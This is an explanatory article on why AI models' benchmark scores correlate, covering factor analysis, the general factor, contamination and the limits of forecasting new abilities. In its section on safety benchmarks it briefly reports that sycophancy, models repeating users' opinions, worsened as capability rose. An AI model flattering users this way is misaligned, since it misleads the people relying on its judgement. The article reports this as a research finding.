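# Correlated benchmark scores across AI models, and what they can and cannot predict about new capabilities

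## Benchmarks, score matrices and two different prediction problems

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and outside testers use to compare AI models. One benchmark might contain a few hundred science questions with an answer key. Another might contain real software bugs, each with tests that a correct repair must pass. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on most others, even when the tasks look different. Researchers use this regularity to estimate unmeasured scores and to place models on a single scale of capability. Some also extrapolate it to models that do not exist yet.

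That last use is the contested one, because a pattern among existing models may not carry over to an ability that none of them has. Whether it does affects how much warning people should expect before very powerful AI arrives. The question therefore bears on an older argument over whether takeoff will be slow, with weaker but already important systems arriving well before the strongest, or fast, with AI going from modest to overwhelming capability in a short time.

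### What a benchmark score is

A benchmark score is generally the mean of the marks a scoring rule gives to each item. For a question-answering benchmark, this is usually the percentage of questions a model gets right. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) compares benchmarks to intelligence tests, in which psychologists treat a score on a set of items as a sign of some underlying trait. According to the paper, a benchmark score can fairly directly estimate how a model would do on new items of the same kind, provided that the test items are a random sample of that kind of task, there are enough of them, and the model did not train on them. Any further inference, including every prediction from one benchmark to another, requires more assumptions.

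Scores are also noisy. With n independent questions, a score s (written as a fraction) has a standard error of about √(s(1−s)/n), so a model that gets half of 100 questions right could easily have scored five points higher or lower on another 100. Test conditions also affect scores. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The research group Epoch AI ran the same test 16 times and got an average of 55%. It attributes the gap to differences in settings.

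### Scale and training loss

Most of these models are large language models, neural networks that learn from text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Scaling such a model means giving it more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more data (measured in tokens) or more training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. DeepMind's Chinchilla, introduced in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²³ operations. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but trained on a quarter as much text with about the same compute, so parameter count alone is a poor measure of scale. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates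 that training compute for frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all.

Training loss measures how badly a model predicts its training text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 50%, 2.3 for 10%, and zero only for 100%. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss. Researchers usually report the loss on text they held back from training, which shows whether the improvement carries over to new text.

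The loss falls with scale in a remarkably regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that, so long as data was not the bottleneck, each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. By the same rule a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. A relationship of this kind, in which a constant multiple of the input always produces a constant multiple of the output, is a power law. The later Chinchilla work fitted more than 400 models with a version that has a lower limit, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives as

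$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. For Chinchilla itself the parameter term comes to about 0.08 and the data term to about 0.16. Doubling its data would take only about 0.03 off the loss. Progress on this measure is dependable, and each further step costs a multiple of the last.

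It is less clear why the curve is so smooth. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats the question as open for the kind of loss that language models use. One hypothesis, which *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) credits to work by Michaud and colleagues in 2023, is that a model learns many separate skills, each all at once, roughly in order of how much each one reduces the loss. Averaging over the skills then hides the individual jumps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) shows how this produces a power law. If the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), then a model that has learned the first n skills still has a loss proportional to 1/n^α from the skills it lacks. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) instead uses two measurable properties of the language itself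 to predict how fast loss falls as data increases. If the skills hypothesis is right, what a model can do may change abruptly even while its loss falls smoothly.

Training scale alone also no longer explains a model's scores. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from further training after the initial phase and from extra compute when the model is used, which lets it work through intermediate steps before answering. Two models with the same parameters, data and initial training can now differ a good deal in their scores.

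### A score matrix and its correlations

A score matrix is a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The example here is invented, and its scores are percentages.

| Model | A: school mathematics | B: programming | C: research mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Birch | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| Cedar | 60 | 30 | 5 |
| Elm | 80 | 80 | 40 |

Real matrices are much larger and mostly empty. For *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, which filled only 7.6% of the cells. They then merged near-duplicates and dropped rows and columns with few scores, which left 84 models and 133 benchmarks with 23.3% of the cells filled. Popular models and popular benchmarks have far more scores than the rest, so the gaps are not random.

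Cross-model correlation is the degree to which the models that score higher on one benchmark also score higher on another. The usual measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient. Write u for a model's distance above or below the average on the first benchmark, and v for its distance on the second. With each sum running over all the models, the coefficient is

$$r = \frac{\sum uv}{\sqrt{\left(\sum u^2\right)\left(\sum v^2\right)}}$$

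In the invented table, the average score is 50 on benchmark A and 40 on benchmark B. Ash is 30 points below both averages, so it adds 900 to the numerator. Birch is average on B and adds nothing. Cedar is 10 above on A but 10 below on B, which adds −100, and Elm is 30 above on A and 40 above on B, which adds 1,200. The total is 2,000. The squared deviations sum to 2,000 for A and 2,600 for B, and the square root of their product is about 2,280, so r is 2,000 / 2,280, or 0.88. A value of 1 would mean the four points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 that there is no linear relationship, and −1 that they lie exactly on a falling line.

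Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the models' ranks, so the size of the gaps between scores has no effect. From weakest to strongest, the models rank Ash, Birch, Cedar, Elm on A, and the middle two swap places on B, which gives a coefficient of 0.8. The two measures differ more clearly for A and C. The models are in the same order on both benchmarks, so Spearman's coefficient is 1. Pearson's is only 0.83 because the scores on C rise slowly from 1 to 5 and then jump to 40. Epoch AI uses rank correlations to compare benchmarks because scores bunch up as a benchmark nears its limits, and the relationship between two benchmarks is then seldom a straight line.

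Both coefficients also depend on which models are in the table. Without Ash and Elm, the two remaining models rank in opposite orders on A and B, and the correlation flips to −1. Two models are too few to support a conclusion, but the choice of models also affects correlations in larger tables. Rudvik and Månsson (2018), in *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, warn medical researchers that a wider range of measurements generally produces a higher correlation. AI models often span a very wide range. A benchmark with results from both 2019 and 2025 includes models so far apart in ability that almost any test would rank them the same way.

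### Floors, ceilings and the S-curve

The jump in column C is what we would expect from a hard test. A benchmark mixes items of different difficulty, so its score follows an S-shaped curve as capability increases. Weak models fail nearly all the items, and improvement at that level barely changes the score. The score climbs quickly as models reach the difficulty level of most items, then flattens when only the hardest remain.

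A benchmark's floor and ceiling are the lowest and highest scores it can register, and they need not be 0 and 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that guessing gets a model 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options, and that mistakes in the answer key can keep even an excellent model below 100%. A benchmark barely separates models that score near either limit. For example, Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor, GPT-2, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

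The ceiling is a common problem. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the gap between the best and fifth-best model on each of 60 benchmarks with the expected noise in the scores. It rated 29 of the 60 as highly or very highly saturated, meaning that the test no longer reliably separates the top models. The count depends on how much noise one assumes. Changing that assumption moved most benchmarks to a different saturation band but left their order much the same.

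The standard formula for an S-curve is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). It turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For example, an x of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88%, and 4 gives 98%. Researchers who fit it to a benchmark also estimate the benchmark's difficulty, which is the point on the capability scale where the curve is halfway up, and its slope, which is how steeply the curve rises there.

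The logit is the inverse of the logistic function. For a score p, written as a fraction, it is ln(p/(1−p)), which is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. A gain of five percentage points raises the logit by 0.2 between 50% and 55%, but by 1.8 between 94% and 99%. This fits the intuition that a model has to improve a great deal to remove most of its last few errors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos convert percentage scores to logits before looking for straight-line relationships. In the invented table, the same conversion raises the Pearson correlation between A and C from 0.83 to 0.96.

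The logits of 0 and 100% are infinite, so in practice analysts move these scores slightly inwards. No transformation can separate two models that both score zero.

### Two prediction problems

Suppose a fifth model, Fir, has scored 70 on benchmark A, and nobody has run it on B. The straight line that best fits the other four models is B = A − 10, so the estimate for Fir is 60. This task is called score completion. It fills an empty cell for an existing model, using other models that have scores on both benchmarks. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) gives a real example, with a line fitted to 34 models' scores on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. The correlation is 0.72. The line predicts that a model that solves 80% of the software tasks will get about 87% of GPQA Diamond's science questions right, with a 95% prediction interval of 16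 points either side.

Score completion requires some known scores for the model in question, and enough other models with scores on both the known and the missing benchmarks. Whatever links the known benchmarks to the missing ones in those other models must also link them in the new model. The method doesn't require dates or a theory of how AI progresses. Anyone can check an estimate by running the benchmark.

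A different problem is predicting when a model will first succeed at a benchmark D, on which Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm all score zero. The matrix has no empty cell to fill, because every existing model already has a score on D. D's correlation with any other benchmark is also undefined. Its scores are all the same, so Pearson's formula gives zero divided by zero. Ranking the models doesn't help either, because they all tie.

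Predicting when models will gain an ability they lack therefore requires different information. The forecaster has to decide whether a single success counts as having the ability or whether performance must be reliable. They need a quantity that will keep changing as new models appear, such as training compute, loss or a position on a capability scale, and an estimate of how fast it will change. Above all, they need to know the value of that quantity at which the ability begins. If D requires 100 times the compute of today's largest training run, and compute grows fivefold each year, models would reach it in just under three years. If D requires 10,000 times as much, the wait would be nearly six years, and the four scores of zero are compatible with either case.

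Forecasting future scores on a benchmark that current models have partly solved falls between these two problems. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) shows the usual method. It estimates a model's loss from its parameters and data, fits an S-curve relating loss to benchmark score, and extends the curve to lower losses than any model has yet reached. This extrapolates to models stronger than any used in the fit, but the scores already obtained constrain the curve. Epoch AI limits the method to benchmarks on which models have already made some progress, which excludes a benchmark like D.

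## How strongly scores move together

Both prediction problems depend on how strongly existing scores correlate. Ten benchmarks form 45 pairs, each with its own correlation coefficient. Principal component analysis and factor analysis are statistical methods that condense these coefficients into a few numbers. Factor analysis grew out of research on human intelligence, where people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

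### Principal component analysis

A principal component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, with weights that spread the models out as much as possible. To find it, an analyst first standardises each column of the score matrix by subtracting the column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Every benchmark then has a variance of 1, so a test with widely spread percentages doesn't outweigh one whose scores lie close together. The next step is to arrange the correlations between all pairs of benchmarks in a square matrix, R. For the invented table of Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm, with benchmarks A, B and C in order, it is

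$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.88 & 0.83 \\ 0.88 & 1 & 0.92 \\ 0.83 & 0.92 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weights v are a solution of

$$Rv = \lambda v$$

A list of weights that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of R, and λ is its eigenvalue. If the squares of the weights add up to 1, λ equals the variance of the weighted sum across the models. With K benchmarks, R has K eigenvalues, which add up to K. Dividing the largest by K therefore gives the share of the total variance that the first component explains.

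In the example, the eigenvalues are 2.75, 0.18 and 0.07, so the first component explains 2.75 / 3, or 92%, of the variance. Its weights are 0.57, 0.59 and 0.58, so it is almost a plain average of the standardised scores. It replaces each model's three scores with one, which is −1.84 for Ash, −0.61 for Birch, −0.23 for Cedar and 2.68 for Elm.

This share is closely tied to the average correlation. If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation r, and r were not negative, the first component would explain

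$$\frac{\lambda_1}{K} = r + \frac{1-r}{K}$$

If every pair of ten benchmarks has a correlation of 0.7, the first principal component explains 73% of the variance in scores. With only a few benchmarks, this share can be high even when the correlations are weak. For two uncorrelated benchmarks, it is still 50%.

A table of random numbers also has a first component, which can be large if the table is small. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, measures how large a component chance alone produces. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) shuffled each column of a score matrix separately, 10,000 times, which kept each benchmark's scores but broke any link between benchmarks. A component counts as real only if its eigenvalue is higher than 95% of the corresponding eigenvalues from the shuffled tables.

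An older rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a component varies more than a single benchmark does. The two rules disagree on one of Krakauer's tables, which covers nine models and six benchmarks. Its second eigenvalue was 1.49, high enough to pass the older rule. But one in twenty shuffled tables had a second eigenvalue above 1.92, so parallel analysis rejects the component.

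### Factor analysis and benchmark-specific error

Some of what a benchmark measures is peculiar to that benchmark. An odd instruction or a strict answer format may trip up certain models for reasons that have little to do with the ability in question. Factor analysis gives these effects a separate place. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes the model as

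$$x = Lf + e$$

where x is the list of one AI model's benchmark scores, f its position on one or more hidden factors, and e the part of each score that no other benchmark shares. L holds the loadings, which give the strength of the link between each benchmark and each factor.

With a single factor and standardised scores, a benchmark's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. In the invented table, loadings of 0.89 for A, 0.99 for B and 0.93 for C reproduce all three correlations. Squaring a loading gives the share of that benchmark's variance that comes from the factor, here 79%, 97% and 87%. The other 21% of A's variance is specific to A. The average share from the factor is 88%, a little less than the 92% from principal component analysis.

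Kearns shows that principal component analysis, read as a model of hidden factors, amounts to the same equation with e set to zero. Any quirk of a single benchmark then has to go into the capability estimates.

Kearns also tested whether this matters for prediction by hiding one of 19 tasks at a time and estimating the best models' scores on it from the other 18. Estimates from a factor model that also used parameter counts had a mean squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components. But they were better on only 12 of the 19 tasks, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p = 0.64), so the case for factor analysis so far rests more on principle than on accuracy.

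Published percentages depend partly on the method used. A component and a factor will explain somewhat different shares of the variance in the same data. Some studies also divide by only the variance that the benchmarks have in common, leaving out what is specific to each benchmark, which makes the leading factor look larger.

### Correlations among current benchmarks

Epoch AI compared the benchmarks it tracks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in its summary but 15 in its description of the method. Staff sorted the benchmarks by hand into four categories: mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs across categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as its rank on another mathematics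 test would.

Some coefficients rest on very little data because Epoch AI required only five shared models per pair of benchmarks. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and 14 of those correlate with any given order at 0.7 or higher. Two unrelated benchmarks with five shared models would therefore reach 0.7 about 12% of the time. The median across all pairs is less affected by chance than any single coefficient, although the coefficients aren't independent because the same models appear in many pairs.

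*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger sample. It used scores for 156 models from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, keeping ten widely used benchmarks with results for more than 100 models. Parallel analysis identified one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. If one factor describes the data adequately, any two of the ten benchmarks should correlate at about 0.58 or more (0.76 × 0.76). The paper interprets the result as evidence that standard benchmarks are largely redundant.

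### One factor or several

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first factor analysis of language models. It used 29 models and 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language-model tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The analysis found three factors, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), next-token prediction, called language modelling (31%), and reasoning (17%).

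The three factors were correlated. Models with better comprehension also tended to reason better (a correlation of 0.51), so a more general factor could underlie both. But models with additional training to follow instructions did better on reasoning (0.44) and worse on language modelling (−0.50), a trade-off that a single score per model would hide.

With barely more AI models than tasks, the three-factor model fit the data poorly. It scored 0.70 on a common fit index, where 1 is perfect and 0.90 is the usual minimum. Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method better suited to small samples and again found groups of tasks that they could label reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

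Ilić and Gignac (2023) studied many more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 from the public leaderboard of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The correlations among their 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73. In people, correlations among a broad set of mental tests typically average 0.45 to 0.50, and a general factor explains 40% to 50% of the variance.

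Part of the gap may come from test length. AI benchmarks often have hundreds or thousands of questions, so their scores are less noisy than those of a human test short enough to finish in one sitting. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at their six shortest tests, none with more than 53 questions, the average correlation fell to 0.63, which is still well above the human figure.

Ilić and Gignac had expected four separate abilities, based on a theory of human intelligence, but their model of these abilities gave impossible results, including negative variances. Parallel analysis suggested a single dimension, but a one-factor model fitted badly. They note that parallel analysis picks the wrong number of factors in about a quarter of cases. Their final model combines a general factor with a smaller one for knowledge and reading.

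In that model the general factor explains 65.6% of the variance, which later papers round to 66%. Other papers cite 85% for the study, a figure that appears to come from an earlier version that Ilić wrote alone. Even the lower figure may be somewhat inflated. Nine of the twelve tests came from one benchmark, MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and some of them correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. Ilić and Gignac warn that a narrow selection of tests can make a general factor look stronger than it is.

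The number of factors an analysis finds also depends on the amount of data. Kearns used 4,395 models, far more than the other studies, and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems that were difficult for earlier models. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, but individual pairs ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. Parallel analysis, which keeps factors whose eigenvalues are larger than those from random data, kept five. With thousands of models, the random eigenvalues stay close to 1, so even a modest secondary pattern can exceed them. Finding only one factor among 20 or 30 models is therefore weak evidence that only one exists.

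Kearns's results also show how much the factors can depend on the units of the scores. With raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks had in common. Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected model size, and adjusting for parameter count lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. But in an analysis that left out parameter counts, converting the scores to logits, with a correction for guessing, was enough to replace the dominant factor with two that accounted for 41% and 37%.

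The effect of using logits varies by dataset. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the first component explains 79.4% of the total variance, and using logits makes that share larger.

### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer's title refers to a change over time. "G" is the paper's name for the first principal component, after psychologists' "g" for general intelligence. The data cover 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Nineteen of them have scores on all five main benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). For these 19 models, the first eigenvalue is 4.50 out of a possible 5, so G explains 90% of the variance. The second eigenvalue, 0.35, is far below what shuffled data produce.

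Krakauer divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis within each, leaving out GPQA Diamond, to look for change over time. The last column below shows the threshold from parallel analysis, which is the share of variance that shuffled scores exceed 5% of the time.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share | Threshold from shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
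| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | not available |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 64% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | not available |

The "rise" is the share's climb to 92% in the second period, and the "fall" is its decline afterwards, to 77% in the third period when GPQA Diamond is included. The benchmarks agreed less with one another during the fall, but the models kept improving, and newer ones scored higher on the component than older ones.

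Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 the leading developers were all training larger networks on more text, which improved every skill at once. Their methods later diverged. For example, some built models that reason at length before answering, and others specialised in code or relied more on outside tools.

The samples are too small to establish this. The middle two periods have eight and seven models, and the last has only four, too few for parallel analysis. The first component's share in that last period, 64%, is no higher than the threshold for seven models, and thresholds rise as samples shrink. A formal test for a change in early 2024 was significant (p = 0.004), but it used overlapping samples, each adding one model to the previous one, and Krakauer cautions that this can confuse a general time trend with a change in structure. Across these samples, the first component's share never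 fell below 90%.

Ceiling effects could also explain part of the decline. On the five main benchmarks, the average score rose from 59% in the second period to 80% in the third. Near a ceiling, noise makes up more of the differences between models, which lowers correlations even if developers all still use the same recipe.

The paper's most striking exception to the general pattern is the correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Krakauer takes this as a sign that writing code and answering difficult knowledge questions are nearly independent. But only nine models have scores on all six benchmarks in that comparison, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.64 to 0.69, and the true correlation could be fairly strong in either direction.

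### Safety benchmarks

The general factor also shows up in tests meant to measure something other than ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI safety benchmarks track general capability. They ran a principal component analysis on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks to give each model a capability score. The first component explained 71% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78% among 27 base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions or hold a conversation. They then calculated the rank correlation between models' capability scores and their results on each safety benchmark, with signs set so that a higher result always meant a safer model.

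MT-Bench rates the quality of a chatbot's answers, and developers have used it to measure alignment with human preferences. Its correlation was 0.79, higher than the average correlation of 0.68 among the capability benchmarks themselves, so by this standard it is as much a capability test as they are.

The conference version by Ren and colleagues, which used 22 chat models, covers a wider range of safety tests:

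| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids common misconceptions | 0.83 |
| ETHICS | The model recognises ordinary moral judgements | 0.80 |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | The model seeks less power in text adventure games | 0.46 |
| CrowS-Pairs | The model shows less social stereotyping | 0.18 |
| Sycophancy | The model is less inclined to repeat the user's opinion | −0.73 |
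| WMDP (biology) | The model knows less that could help make biological weapons | −0.87 |

A strong negative correlation is also a sign that a benchmark tracks capability. WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, is an example, because more capable models know more. CrowS-Pairs results are only weakly related to a model's capability.

Ren and colleagues worry that a developer could train a more capable model, see its score rise on something like TruthfulQA, and present the improvement as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. The underlying problem can still be important when the correlation is high. A high correlation may be good news, since the problem should then shrink as models improve. A low correlation isn't enough to make a benchmark good, because a test that measured only noise would have one too.

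Some scores did not improve with capability. Sycophancy got worse as capability increased, and resistance to several kinds of harmful request hardly changed among chat models. A model's capability score is a good predictor of its TruthfulQA result but a poor predictor of its CrowS-Pairs score.

### Missing scores, unexplained variance and untested abilities

Most of these shares come from incomplete tables. In Krakauer's matrix, 246 of the 546 cells have a score. One way to deal with the gaps is to drop every model that lacks a result. Requiring all five main benchmarks reduces the 39 models to 19. Adding MMLU-Pro as a sixth leaves nine, and the first component's share falls from 90% to 62%. The effect of the new benchmark cannot be separated from the effect of losing ten models.

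The alternative is to calculate each correlation from all the models that have both scores. This uses more of the data, but each entry in the correlation matrix may then describe a different group of models. The entries can even be inconsistent with one another, in which case the matrix has a negative eigenvalue. Each eigenvalue should be the variance of a component, and a variance can't be negative.

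Neither approach corrects for the pattern of missing scores. Older models lack scores on newer benchmarks because those benchmarks did not exist yet, and developers seldom run new models on old tests. Few models have scores on both the oldest and the newest benchmarks, so the data provide the least evidence about pairs of benchmarks released furthest apart.

How strongly scores correlate also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted tests that psychologists use to examine specific mental functions. Across ten models, the average score on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the average score on 11 standard benchmarks. But one part of the set, a multiple-choice version of a visual pattern puzzle, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the benchmark average. The sample is small, but it shows how a general factor can dominate popular benchmarks without extending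 to every task.

Even when a factor explains most of a benchmark's variance, predictions based on it can have sizeable errors. The typical error is the square root of the unexplained variance, so a factor that explains 75% of the variance leaves an error of half a standard deviation. In Ilić and Gignac's data, scores on a test had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points on average. A prediction from the general factor alone would therefore typically miss by about 10 points if the factor explained 75% of the variance, and by about six if it explained 90%. That is accurate enough to tell weak models from strong ones, but often not to rank the leading models, whose scores may be only a few points apart.

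The calculation leaves out abilities that no model has yet. A benchmark like D, on which every model scores zero, has no defined correlation with the others, so the analyst has to exclude it. The first component would explain 92% of the variance in the remaining scores whether the next model solves D or no model does for many years.

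## Why scores rise together

Several things could make scores rise together, possibly in combination. Larger models may have more of some ability that every benchmark draws on. Developers may improve many separate skills at once, or train on material that resembles the tests. The benchmarks that people build and report may cover only a narrow part of what models could do. Some of the correlation may come from comparing old models with new ones. Each explanation leads to a different prediction about skills that no benchmark covers.

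### Old and new models in one table

Suppose three older models score (20, 30), (25, 25) and (30, 20) on two benchmarks, and three newer ones score (70, 80), (75, 75) and (80, 70). Within each generation, a model that does better on one benchmark does worse on the other, and the correlation is −1. With all six models in one table, the average is 50 on both benchmarks, and Pearson's formula gives

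$$r = \frac{600+625+600+600+625+600}{\sqrt{3850 \times 3850}} = \frac{3650}{3850} \approx 0.95$$

The gap between the generations accounts for all of this. Each generation's average is 25 points from the overall average on both benchmarks, which contributes 6 × 25 × 25 = 3,750 to the numerator. The trade-off within generations contributes only −100.

The first principal component of this table would explain 97% of the variance. But a line fitted to all six models predicts that the newer model that scored 70 on the first benchmark will score about 69 on the second, and that the one that scored 80 will score about 78. They actually scored 80 and 70. The line's predictions separate new models from old ones, but rank the new ones in the wrong order.

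Real tables also mix models released years apart, which Epoch AI thinks partly explains the high correlations it found. Krakauer estimated the size of this effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and correlating what was left. Release date alone explained from 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K to 72% on GPQA Diamond. With the time trend removed, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation was still 0.71.

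That suggests pooling inflates the correlation but doesn't create most of it, although the sample had only 19 models. Adjusting for release date is also imperfect. If newer models are better because they have more of some general ability, subtracting the time trend removes part of a real effect. Developers also often release small and large models at the same time, and the adjustment doesn't remove the differences between them.

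Scores for unrelated systems can correlate because both rise over time. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can handle. This length doubled about every 3 months in competition mathematics (16-fold a year) and about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software (roughly 1.5-fold a year). The two would correlate strongly across years, although a better mathematics model does not improve Tesla's software.

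### Which benchmarks exist

A factor analysis can find only abilities on which the models in the table differ. The ADeLe Team, who rate models on 18 abilities chosen in advance, point out that an ability will not appear as a factor if most models of a generation have it or if most lack it. They think studies disagree about the number of factors partly for this reason and partly because the range of tests is narrow. They are promoting an alternative method, but they are right on this point, as the column of zeros for benchmark D showed.

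The range of tests has been narrow. None of the 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac used measured spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed. If the choice of benchmarks explains part of the correlation, less familiar tests should correlate less with the rest. Haznitrama and colleagues found almost no correlation between a visual pattern puzzle and standard benchmarks, which fits that prediction, but this is only one test on ten models.

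### A shared ability that improves with scale

If scale improves an ability that all benchmarks draw on, the general factor should increase with model size. In Ilić and Gignac's data it did, with a correlation of 0.54 across 577 models. The factor rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. Their smaller factor for knowledge and reading also rose steeply at first but stopped improving beyond about 15 billion parameters.

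The correlation of 0.54 between model size and the general factor means size explains about 29% of the factor's variance. However, Ilić and Gignac couldn't adjust for the amount of training data, because too few developers had published it. They also leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only "achievement", meaning what models have learned from their training material.

Even a strong link to scale would not show that there is a single ability. Psychologists have had the same argument about human intelligence. One alternative that Krakauer mentions goes back to Godfrey Thomson, who proposed in 1916 that mental tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small abilities. Suppose there are very many such abilities, all independent and equally important. If one test draws on a random fraction p of them and another on a random fraction q, the correlation between the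 tests is

$$r = \sqrt{pq}$$

Two tests that each use 70% of the abilities would correlate at 0.7, about the level typical of AI benchmarks. This fits the hypothesis that a language model's loss falls smoothly because the model learns many separate skills. A larger model would have more of these skills and so do better on most tests, but no single ability would explain the improvement.

### Training close to the tests

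Developers try to keep test questions out of their training data, but their filters mostly look for matching text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training items that are worded differently from a test question but teach a model how to solve it. They searched a 1% sample of the initial training text for Olmo 3, an open model, and all of its later-stage training data. They found at least one such near-duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the near-duplicates.

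Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on near-duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, although the model had seen no version of the questions in the other half. The researchers estimated that a realistic rate of near-duplicates was 4 in 10,000 training items. At that rate, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

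Scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't improve. The comparison test for MuSR may have been too hard to show a gain, which weakens this evidence. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, and random guessing would give about 24%.

Gains confined to one benchmark should weaken its correlation with others. Near-duplicates of test questions in training data could strengthen correlations only if models that had more of them for one benchmark also had more for the others. That is plausible, since a developer that collects more data will probably pick up more material resembling all the tests.

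Broader kinds of preparation can raise several scores at once. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied "training on the test task", such as adding practice questions in a benchmark's format to the training data. They regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Among 56 base models, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones with the same training compute by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

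After all the models received the same additional training on multiple-choice questions or mathematics problems, both gaps between newer and older models shrank to about half a point, which was not statistically significant. The older models had gained much more from the training. This suggests that the newer models' advantage came largely from earlier preparation for the same kind of task.

The effect seems to come from practice with the task. On two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage in the usual format, which compares the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer. They had a clear advantage when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple-choice questions in the style of MMLU. Memorised answers don't explain this difference. Practice with multiple-choice questions could therefore raise scores on many benchmarks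 together, even if the models' knowledge of the subjects stayed the same.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the same idea in a larger experiment on correlations, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They used 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks that come with training questions. They trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 copies in all, and tested each copy on that benchmark's held-out questions. This procedure, which they call train-before-test, compares what models can do after equal practice.

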